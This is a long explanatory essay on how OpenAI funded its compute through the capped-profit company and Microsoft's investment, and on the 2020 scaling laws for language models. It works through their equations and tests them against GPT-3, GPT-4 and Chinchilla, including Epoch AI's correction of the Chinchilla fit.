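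Nine days earlier, Altman had given Musk a very different account of the finances, saying that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He was also negotiating to stop renting machines from Google, the company OpenAI most wanted to beat, and rent them from Microsoft instead. When OpenAI created its for-profit company, it wanted to grow much faster than its existing funds would allow, but it was not about to run out of money.

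### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced its new company, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019, and first gave compute as a reason. It had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and had decided to scale up much faster than it had planned in 2015. The word "firsthand" points to OpenAI's own projects, especially Dota 2, and the announcement includes no doubling time. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and for "attracting and retaining talented people".

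A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't offer investors a share of its profits or pay its staff partly in shares. A normal company can do both, but its directors usually have to look after the shareholders. OpenAI LP was a compromise. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but the original nonprofit controlled it and they could earn only up to a fixed multiple:

investor's return = the smaller of (share of profits) and (cap × investment).

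The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds, when the risk would be smaller.

This was a very loose limit. An investment that grows a hundredfold in ten years returns about 58 percent a year, which few investments achieve. For the cap to matter, OpenAI had to become one of the most successful companies in history. OpenAI did expect that, and wrote that if it succeeded it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. Someone who believed this could see the cap as a promise to give most of the money away, but there was no reason to expect the nonprofit to ever receive anything from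 it if OpenAI became an ordinary software company.

OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to own stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost money. The early investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm.

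About 100 people worked at OpenAI LP, and OpenAI said their daily work would not change. For four months, OpenAI planned to concentrate "exclusively" on new AI technologies, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI.

### Microsoft's first billion dollars

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion, roughly seven times the total donors had given the nonprofit. The two companies agreed to develop supercomputers together. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so any of the money OpenAI spent on cloud computing would go back to Microsoft.

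Brockman, who wrote the announcement, explained the deal almost entirely in terms of compute. Building ever more powerful systems "requires a lot of capital for computational power", he wrote. OpenAI would raise money by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Selling a product was the more obvious option, but it would have changed what the laboratory worked on. OpenAI had already given up the idea of waiting for AGI before earning anything, because it needed to pay for computers.

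As evidence, Brockman listed an advance for every year from 2012 to 2019, including image recognition, machine translation and writing text. He wrote that all of them came from inventive uses of neural networks together with increasing computational power. The entry for 2013, simple video games, is presumably DQN, which used far less compute than AlexNet had the year before. Microsoft also could not tell from the list what another billion dollars' worth of compute would achieve.

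Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury that OpenAI had asked for more data and computing resources, saying they would make its systems far more powerful, according to AM 870 The Answer. OpenAI was using claim 2, that performance improves predictably with compute, to pitch Microsoft. Scott said most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical". He described the projects that OpenAI wanted, and that Microsoft eventually helped with, as very capital-intensive, such as giant data centers.

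A demonstration of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, may have done more to persuade Microsoft to invest than any argument about compute. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's robots and game-playing programs, but GPT-2 changed the discussion. The demonstration was enough for Gates to approve the investment, according to Wink. Microsoft sells word processors, so it had an obvious use for software that wrote passable text but not for a Dota 2 bot.

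The scaling laws were published too late to justify either the Microsoft deal or OpenAI LP. Amodei recalled first seeing the scaling results in 2019, so someone may have mentioned them to Microsoft before July. These unpublished results are much less likely to have led to OpenAI LP, because Altman had been working on a fundraising structure since at least January 2018. Scott's account of the pitch includes no curve or equation. In 2019, Microsoft was betting on a few impressive systems and the judgment of the people who built them.

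### Google, salaries, control and personal gain

Competition with Google comes up throughout the record. Musk compared OpenAI with Google in nearly every message about money, and Sutskever counted Google's chips. Much of Musk's testimony was about the search for enough funding to compete with Google and other for-profit companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Microsoft also wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research. The desire to compete is hard to separate from the need for compute, because how much compute OpenAI "needed" depended largely on how much Google had. OpenAI could have stayed a charity for much longer if it had been content to publish useful research from third place. The focus on Google shows that the founders relied on claim 3, that the laboratory with the most compute will lead, well before anyone had good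 evidence for it.

Recruitment was a reason that depended less on compute. According to Wink's notes on Hao's book, a bidding war with Google pushed Sutskever's potential salary above $2 million before OpenAI launched. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the laboratory was short of "smart people trying out ideas", and Brockman wrote six months later that pay was almost the only reason it lost people. The 2019 announcement promised employees "startup-like equity", which a nonprofit cannot offer. OpenAI would therefore have had some reason to become a company even if compute had been free. But a few hundred salaries would not have cost billions of dollars a year, so compute explains how much money OpenAI needed better than it explains why OpenAI became a company.

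Musk's lawyers argued that the real motive was personal gain. In their closing arguments they said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Their best evidence was Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him why he hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

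OpenAI answered that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in which he held most of the shares. Its lawyers also argued that his donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The emails support the point about Musk, but that point isn't a full answer, since both sides could have wanted a for-profit company for selfish reasons.

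The journal and the September 2017 email show that Brockman was thinking about getting rich while he helped design the company. They don't show that he invented the need for compute as an excuse. Sutskever had asked for ten times as many GPUs in June, before any of the published messages mention shares. Musk had also insisted in writing that OpenAI needed billions, though he had a strong reason to deny it at trial. Brockman probably believed the argument about compute and also stood to gain from it. The potential gain gave him less reason to look hard for a way to raise the money without shares, which may be one reason the published messages contain so little about how much donors or governments might have paid.

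The court did not decide between these explanations. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit for suing was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

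## The 2020 scaling laws: experiments, equations and predictions

OpenAI already had its for-profit company and Microsoft's first billion dollars when it published equations for how much a language model improves with more compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that a few short formulas fitted the results. This provided the measurement that claim 2 had lacked, at least for language.

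Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had started working with OpenAI. Sam McCandlish had studied batch sizes at OpenAI in 2018, and Dario Amodei guided the project. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, recalled beginning with "the dumbest possible question". People kept saying big data was important, so he asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. He said the team had results across many orders of magnitude by 2019, and Amodei also recalled first seeing them that year. Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, described his co-authors as physicists looking for a middle ground between mathematicians, who prove things, and engineers, who try things to see what works. They wanted rules that made good predictions, even if nobody knew why the rules held.

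### What the experiments measured

Kaplan and colleagues scored each language model by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token),

averaged over text that the model had not seen in training. A model that typically gives the right token a 10 percent chance has a loss of 2.30, and at 20 percent the loss is 1.61. Guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. No model can reach zero, because a writer can nearly always continue a sentence in more than one way.

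The text came from WebText2, OpenAI's collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The team varied the model's size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the amount of training text from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They also varied the number and width of the layers, the batch size, and the length of the passages, which was normally 1,024 tokens. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using 512 passages each time. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection.

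These parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. In the smallest models, the embeddings hold nearly all the parameters. A network with one layer and a width of eight has 768 parameters by this count and another 410,000 in its embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out because the results then fell on a single line. When they counted every parameter, models with different numbers of layers followed different curves.

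### From model size to compute

The compute for a transformer follows from its parameter count. Suppose each layer represents a token by d numbers. The attention part of the layer, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, has four matrices of d × d parameters. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, normally has two matrices of d × 4d. Together they have 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters, so a model's size is

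N = 12 × layers × d².

Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so total training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × tokens processed.

Kaplan and colleagues based their forecasts for much larger models on training runs that were small even by the standards of 2017. Their design with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion parameters. Training it on 131 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 13 petaflop/s-days, which is less than 1 percent of what AlphaGo Zero used.

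The estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Including it increases the total by a fraction equal to the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width. For passages of 1,024 tokens, this adds 5 percent at a width of 1,600, but more than ten times the original estimate at a width of eight. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the omission could distort their results for narrow models reading long passages. It matters little for large models, and Epoch AI still describes the factor of six as the common rule for language models.

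### Three power laws

Each of the main equations describes the loss, L, of a model limited by one factor, with plenty of the others.

- Model size: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076. The team trained each model on the full collection until more training hardly helped, so that only its size held it back.
- Data: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training set. The team trained one design with about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller parts of the collection, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell.
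- Compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days. This law assumes unlimited data, the best model size for the budget, and batches small enough to waste no compute.

The large constants depend on how the program divides text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much the loss falls with each increase in model size, data or compute.

| What increases | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
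|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 16% lower | 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% lower | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | 1 million times |

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050 = 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about 1 million, times as much compute. The 300,000-fold growth on OpenAI's 2018 chart would cut a language model's loss by 47 percent. These returns are poor, as Garfinkel had suspected, though slightly better than the 9 percent cut per tenfold increase that Baidu's results imply.

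The predicted improvement looks less discouraging when expressed as probabilities. Increasing compute from 1 to 10,000 petaflop/s-days lowers the predicted loss from 2.66 to 1.68, which raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from 7 percent to 19 percent.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude and the size law over six, but the data law over little more than two. The team also had to adjust the compute law before using it for forecasts. Nearly all the models had trained with the same batch of about 524,000 tokens, and McCandlish's earlier work had shown that a batch can be too large to use compute well. For language models, the batch size at which this starts to matter depended on the loss and not on the size of the model:

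critical batch size ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens.

At a loss of 4, the critical batch size is about 260,000 tokens, so training with tiny batches could have reached the same loss with two-thirds less compute, though more slowly. At a loss of 3, the saving is only a third. The adjustment therefore reduced the compute estimates more for weak models, which flattened the line and lowered the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. With the higher exponent, halving the loss would take 190,000 times the compute instead of a million times, so extrapolating this far requires knowing the exponent to the third decimal place.

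### Model size and data together

A laboratory that enlarges its model without adding text will eventually get nothing for it, because the model starts to memorize its training set. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one equation:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀/D]^0.103,

with N₀ = 6.4 × 10^13 and D₀ = 1.8 × 10^13. The exponent for data is slightly different here because they fitted all the results at once. When D is huge, the second term vanishes and only model size matters. When N is huge, only data matters.

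For example, the equation gives a loss of 2.76 for a model with 100 million parameters and unlimited training text, and 2.32 for one with a billion parameters, a reduction of 16 percent. If both models are trained on only 220 million tokens, the losses are 3.28 and 3.22, a reduction of less than 2 percent.

The equation fitted well except with the smallest training set, which had 22 million tokens and took only 40 updates to pass through once. The equation implies that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty. The full dataset was enough for models of up to about a billion parameters.

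### How to divide a compute budget

A laboratory with a fixed budget can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly. To find the best choice, the team fitted another equation to the progress of each model during training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76,

where S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The second is what it still has to learn.

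With compute fixed, a model that is 1 percent larger gets about 1 percent fewer updates, so the first term falls by 0.077 percent and the second rises by 0.76 percent. These changes cancel out, and the loss is at its lowest, when the second term is about a tenth of the first. The laboratory should therefore stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would reach if training continued until the loss stopped falling.

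Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was 2 percent above its converged value. Their method would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates, and 65 percent less compute. This works because large models learn more from each token. The largest models needed almost 100 times less text than the smallest to reach the same loss.

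The best model size grows as the compute budget to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens grows as the budget to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large and is trained on 1.9 times as much text.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 |
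| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 1.88 |

A real run would use about twice the compute shown, because the token counts assume training at the critical batch size, which takes less time but wastes some computation.

The rule strongly favored very large models. If compute grew a billionfold, the model would grow about 4 million times and the text only 270 times. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". This was convenient for a laboratory planning to spend heavily, because text would not run short for a long time and the number of training updates would grow very slowly, as compute to the power 0.03. Almost all the extra text could go into larger batches, which more chips could process in parallel. The main obstacles were buying the chips and splitting one very large model among them, and the researchers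 called for more work on how to split models.

Small errors in model size waste little compute. By the team's equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. An error in the exponent is more serious because its effect grows with the amount of compute. If the true exponent were 0.50, someone who used 0.73 to plan a run with 1,000 times the compute of the experiments would build a model about five times too big. Later experiments put the exponent near 0.50, and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to the small scale of the team's experiments and the omission of embeddings from its parameter counts. The team had also not tried higher learning rates, which change the parameters more at each update, for the short runs that its rule recommended.

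### Shape and older network designs

Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers and their width, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

Choosing a good model shape lowers the loss by only a few percent, far less than a million times more parameters would, but getting the same gain from more compute would be expensive. By the compute law, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about 1.8 times the compute. Choosing a good shape is therefore still worthwhile, though a laboratory can do it once and then concentrate on scale.

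The kind of network mattered more than its proportions. The team trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the transformer, on the same text. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in the passage. The LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The paper's evidence that design hardly matters comes from varying the proportions of one very good design, the transformer, which Google researchers had invented less than three years earlier. The common summary of the paper, that only scale matters, is therefore too strong.

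Recurrent transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse for the same compute. The better design depends on whether a laboratory is limited by memory or by compute.

### No theory behind the lines

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the power laws, and they wrote that this made it hard to tell when to trust them. A power law fitted the results visibly better than a logarithmic curve, but many things in nature appear to follow power laws only over a limited range. The team left one-layer networks out of the fits because they made a lump in the compute curve, and the largest networks because they had not finished training. Including these models changed the numbers only marginally, according to the paper.

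Theorists have since made some progress. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) presented what they call the first theory that predicts the exponents for a modern language model. It uses two measurements of the training text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess with more preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable values and closely matched experiments on two collections of text. However, the theory covers only the data law, and OpenAI's case depended mainly on the compute law.

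Researchers also disagree about where such laws come from. Many attribute them to power-law patterns in language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested this with transformers that learned to predict random walks, in which a point hops between connected nodes of a graph. Scaling laws appeared even when the data had no power-law pattern. Patterns in language could still set the exponent without being the reason a law exists. Nobody can yet derive how far the compute law should extend.

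Kaplan, a physicist by training, answered this in 2025 by saying that something true over many orders of magnitude will probably stay true for a long time. He added that he mostly used the laws to check for broken training, because whenever scaling had seemed to fail in the previous five years, "it was because we were doing it wrong". Assuming that the training is at fault is useful in a laboratory, and his record of finding the faults is some evidence for the laws. But the assumption also makes the laws hard to refute, and Baidu's retuning of the networks that missed its trend line raises the same problem.

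### Lower loss and useful ability

The compute law predicts only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They thought smooth loss curves might hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", models trained on web pages also improved steadily at predicting books and Wikipedia articles, though their error was higher on this unfamiliar text by a roughly constant amount. This shows that the models were not just learning patterns specific to one collection of text, but the tests still measured only prediction.

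In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added better evidence in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers on images, video and mathematics problems and found similar laws, except that the loss approached a fixed floor instead of zero. Some of the image models came close to that floor, so further reductions in loss were tiny. When the team then trained these models to classify photographs, errors kept falling at the same steady rate as the models got larger, so a small improvement in loss can matter a lot.

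In another of their tests, models of increasing size answered questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest didn't seem to understand the questions. Larger ones favored George Washington for both, and only the largest got both right. The probability of the correct answer rose fairly smoothly with size, but a user would have seen the answer change from wrong to right. A laboratory can't predict from the loss curve which answers will change, or when.

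The results in mathematics were less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than any they had trained on, but only because they had learned the training problems better. A small model and a large one with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that predict technical measures, not value to users. It warns that economic returns may not rise smoothly with compute.

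### The contradiction near 10,000 petaflop/s-days

Kaplan and colleagues knew their laws could not hold forever, since text is never perfectly predictable and the loss has to level off above zero. They also found that the laws contradict one another long before the loss gets near zero.

Under the allocation rule, the amount of training text grows slowly with compute. The data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with that much text. Along the recommended path, this limit falls as compute to the power −0.026, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls faster, as compute to the power −0.050. On a chart with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross.

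| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the best model would have about a trillion parameters, so at least one law must fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues said this very rough estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Doubling the training text at every compute budget would raise the crossing point more than tenfold.

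"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Reaching it would take about 750 times the compute of the paper's largest standard run, but only about five times what DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. A large technology company could afford such a run.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mean a model of that size has learned everything text can reliably teach. If so, the loss there, about 1.7, would be close to the natural unpredictability of language, and the laws would understate the value of compute. Going from 10 to 100 petaflop/s-days lowers the total loss by 11 percent, but it would remove nearly 40 percent of the loss above 1.7. However, this is a large conclusion to draw from two extrapolated lines, and a small error in either exponent could produce the same crossing.

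Henighan and colleagues proposed a less dramatic explanation after finding a similar conflict in models of small images. Larger models learn more from each pass through the data and get closer to the data law's limit. Once they reach it, the compute curve should bend and follow the data curve. The best balance between model size and data might then change too, in which case the rule favoring enormous models would be temporary. Henighan and colleagues had not tested this. Even with results from much larger language models, they could not find a floor for the loss on text.

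### From a record of spending to a forecast

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, and that more compute seemed to help. The 2020 equations quantified the benefit, predicting that each tenfold increase in compute would lower a language model's loss by 11 percent. Brown compared the equations to a production function, the formula economists use for how much output a producer gets from given inputs.

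The equations let a laboratory estimate a model's loss before buying any chips. At the cloud price that Lohn and Musser later used, with chips running at 30 percent of full speed, a petaflop/s-day costs about $1,500. Expanding a training run from 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s-days would add $1.4 million to its cost and lower the predicted loss from 2.11 to 1.88. A second tenfold increase would add $14 million and lower the predicted loss to 1.68. A third would add $135 million, but it lies beyond the point where the equations contradict each other.

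The paper was therefore a good argument for a training run costing several million dollars, but a much weaker one for the billions OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed. Those billions were meant to pay for many experiments, supercomputers and staff, not a single run. Still, anyone who used the scaling laws to justify runs costing hundreds of millions had to assume that a similar law would hold beyond the point where the published ones broke down.

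The equations also did not show that the laboratory with the most compute would lead, which is claim 3. OpenAI published them, and they applied equally to Google. Kaplan said in 2025 that the "holy grail" was a steeper slope, because a developer that had one would gain a bigger advantage over others with every increase in compute.

OpenAI soon acted on the forecast by investing in another two orders of magnitude of compute for GPT-3. According to Brown, the scaling laws and the early signs of practical ability in GPT-2 were enough for it to do so. The scaling laws helped to justify this decision, unlike the creation of the for-profit company and the Microsoft deal. Brown had guessed that there was perhaps a 60 percent chance of the loss staying on the curve, and he recalled that the physicists were more optimistic.

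## Whether the scaling laws held in larger models

As language models grew, more compute kept lowering their loss about as smoothly as OpenAI's researchers had predicted in 2020, but several numbers in the researchers' equations were wrong. The best evidence comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and from Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test a different rule for dividing a compute budget.

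### GPT-3

The largest standard run behind the 2020 equations used about 13 petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), roughly 270 times as much. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million, on 300 billion tokens each. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and they used the scaling laws to help choose GPT-3's size and the amount of training text.

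For GPT-3's compute, the 2020 rule gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens, but OpenAI built a smaller model and trained it on more text.

The loss of the GPT-3 models followed the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues saw only a slight departure from it, if any. OpenAI had published the 2020 curve four months before these results, so it was a real prediction. The results tested the line's slope better than its height, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text.

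The team also tested the models on dozens of tasks, often with 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt. The average score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. One test, LAMBADA, requires a model to guess the last word of a passage. Other researchers had concluded from a recent small gain on it that much more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent without examples, and to 86 percent with them.

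Performance on individual tasks improved much less regularly. The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and got less than 10 percent of anything harder right. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. Memorization doesn't explain the jump, since the team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The jump may be partly due to the difference in size, since GPT-3 is 13 times as large as the next largest model, while every other step in the series is less than threefold.

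The scoring may also exaggerate the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 46 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 10 percent of the time. At 93 percent per digit, that rises to about 80 percent. Steady progress on digits would then look like a sudden new ability.

Some tasks showed no progress. GPT-3 scored 49 percent, no better than guessing, at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No model in the series could reverse the letters of a word.

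### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation. Shortly after training began, OpenAI fitted an equation to models that it had trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = a × C^b + c,

where b is negative and c is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses. The 2020 compute law had no floor. OpenAI used the equation to forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the forecast was highly accurate.

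If Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, each of the small models used at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That would cost about $35,000 per model at the cloud price Lohn and Musser used, with chips running at 30 percent of full speed. A laboratory could therefore check cheaply whether a huge run was likely to lower the loss as planned.

OpenAI also forecast something closer to a useful skill, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve short Python programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and found that

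−average of ln(pass rate) ≈ α × C^(−k),

with positive constants α and k. If a model solves a typical problem 10 percent of the time, the left side is 2.3. Enough extra compute to halve it raises the pass rate to 32 percent, and halving it again raises the pass rate to 56 percent. A regular curve can therefore describe an ability that goes from rare to common within a few steps.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the chart for only the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI had to leave out the hardest problems because nobody can fit a curve to results from small models that never succeed, but those are the problems a planner would most want forecasts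 for.

On one task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, training method and the makeup of its data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can see how far the forecast extrapolated but can't reproduce it. OpenAI also announced these forecasts only after they had come true, so readers can't tell whether other forecasts failed.

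### Chinchilla

In the two years after GPT-3, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but developers trained each on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size in three ways.

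- Training curves: they trained each model size four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
- Fixed budgets: they chose nine budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large gets too little text, so a chart of loss against size has a valley. The bottom of the valley moved with compute to the power 0.49.
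- A fitted equation: they described all the final losses with one formula, which gave a power of 0.46.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the natural unpredictability of text. The term with N is the penalty for a limited model, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. As with the 2020 equations, the best split is where enlarging the model slightly lowers one penalty as much as it raises the other, which makes the best size grow as compute to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, the power is exactly one half.

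All three results are far from the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make both the model and the amount of text about 3.2 times as large, instead of making the model 5.4 times as large and the text 1.9 times as large.

The team then tested the rule on a large model. The team's three methods implied that a model with Gopher's computing budget should have only 40 to 70 billion parameters, so it trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It had about a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, which made it much cheaper to run.

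Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in a few other ways, including a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, so the rule does not account for the whole gap. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Still, they had used the rule to set Chinchilla's size before training it, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test at a quarter of the size.

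### An error in the Chinchilla paper

The fitted equation implied that a model with Chinchilla's compute should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy. They recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color.

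They found that the published equation fitted these runs badly. The original paper also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Measuring it that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the errors arose because the program that adjusted the equation had stopped too early. Rounding also made the equation less accurate. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

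Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation as

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter. This agrees with the other two methods and so strengthens DeepMind's conclusion. The error also shows how easily a large, careful study can get such a fit wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

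### One budget under both rules

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days. The 2020 rule assumes very small batches, and a practical run needs about twice as much compute, so the rule applies to half the budget:

1.3 billion × 3,300^0.73 ≈ 480 billion parameters.

At six operations per parameter per token, the full budget is enough for about 200 billion tokens. The 2022 rule gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The last column shows the corrected equation's result for each plan.

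| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 480 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 | 2.01 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.00 |
| 2022 rule | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 | 1.97 |

The losses look nearly equal because each consists mostly of the floor of 1.82, which no amount of compute can remove. Above that floor, the 2020 plan's loss is about a quarter higher than the 2022 plan's. By the same equation, a laboratory using the 2022 rule could match the 2020 plan's loss with about 30 percent of the compute. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals about nine months of growth.

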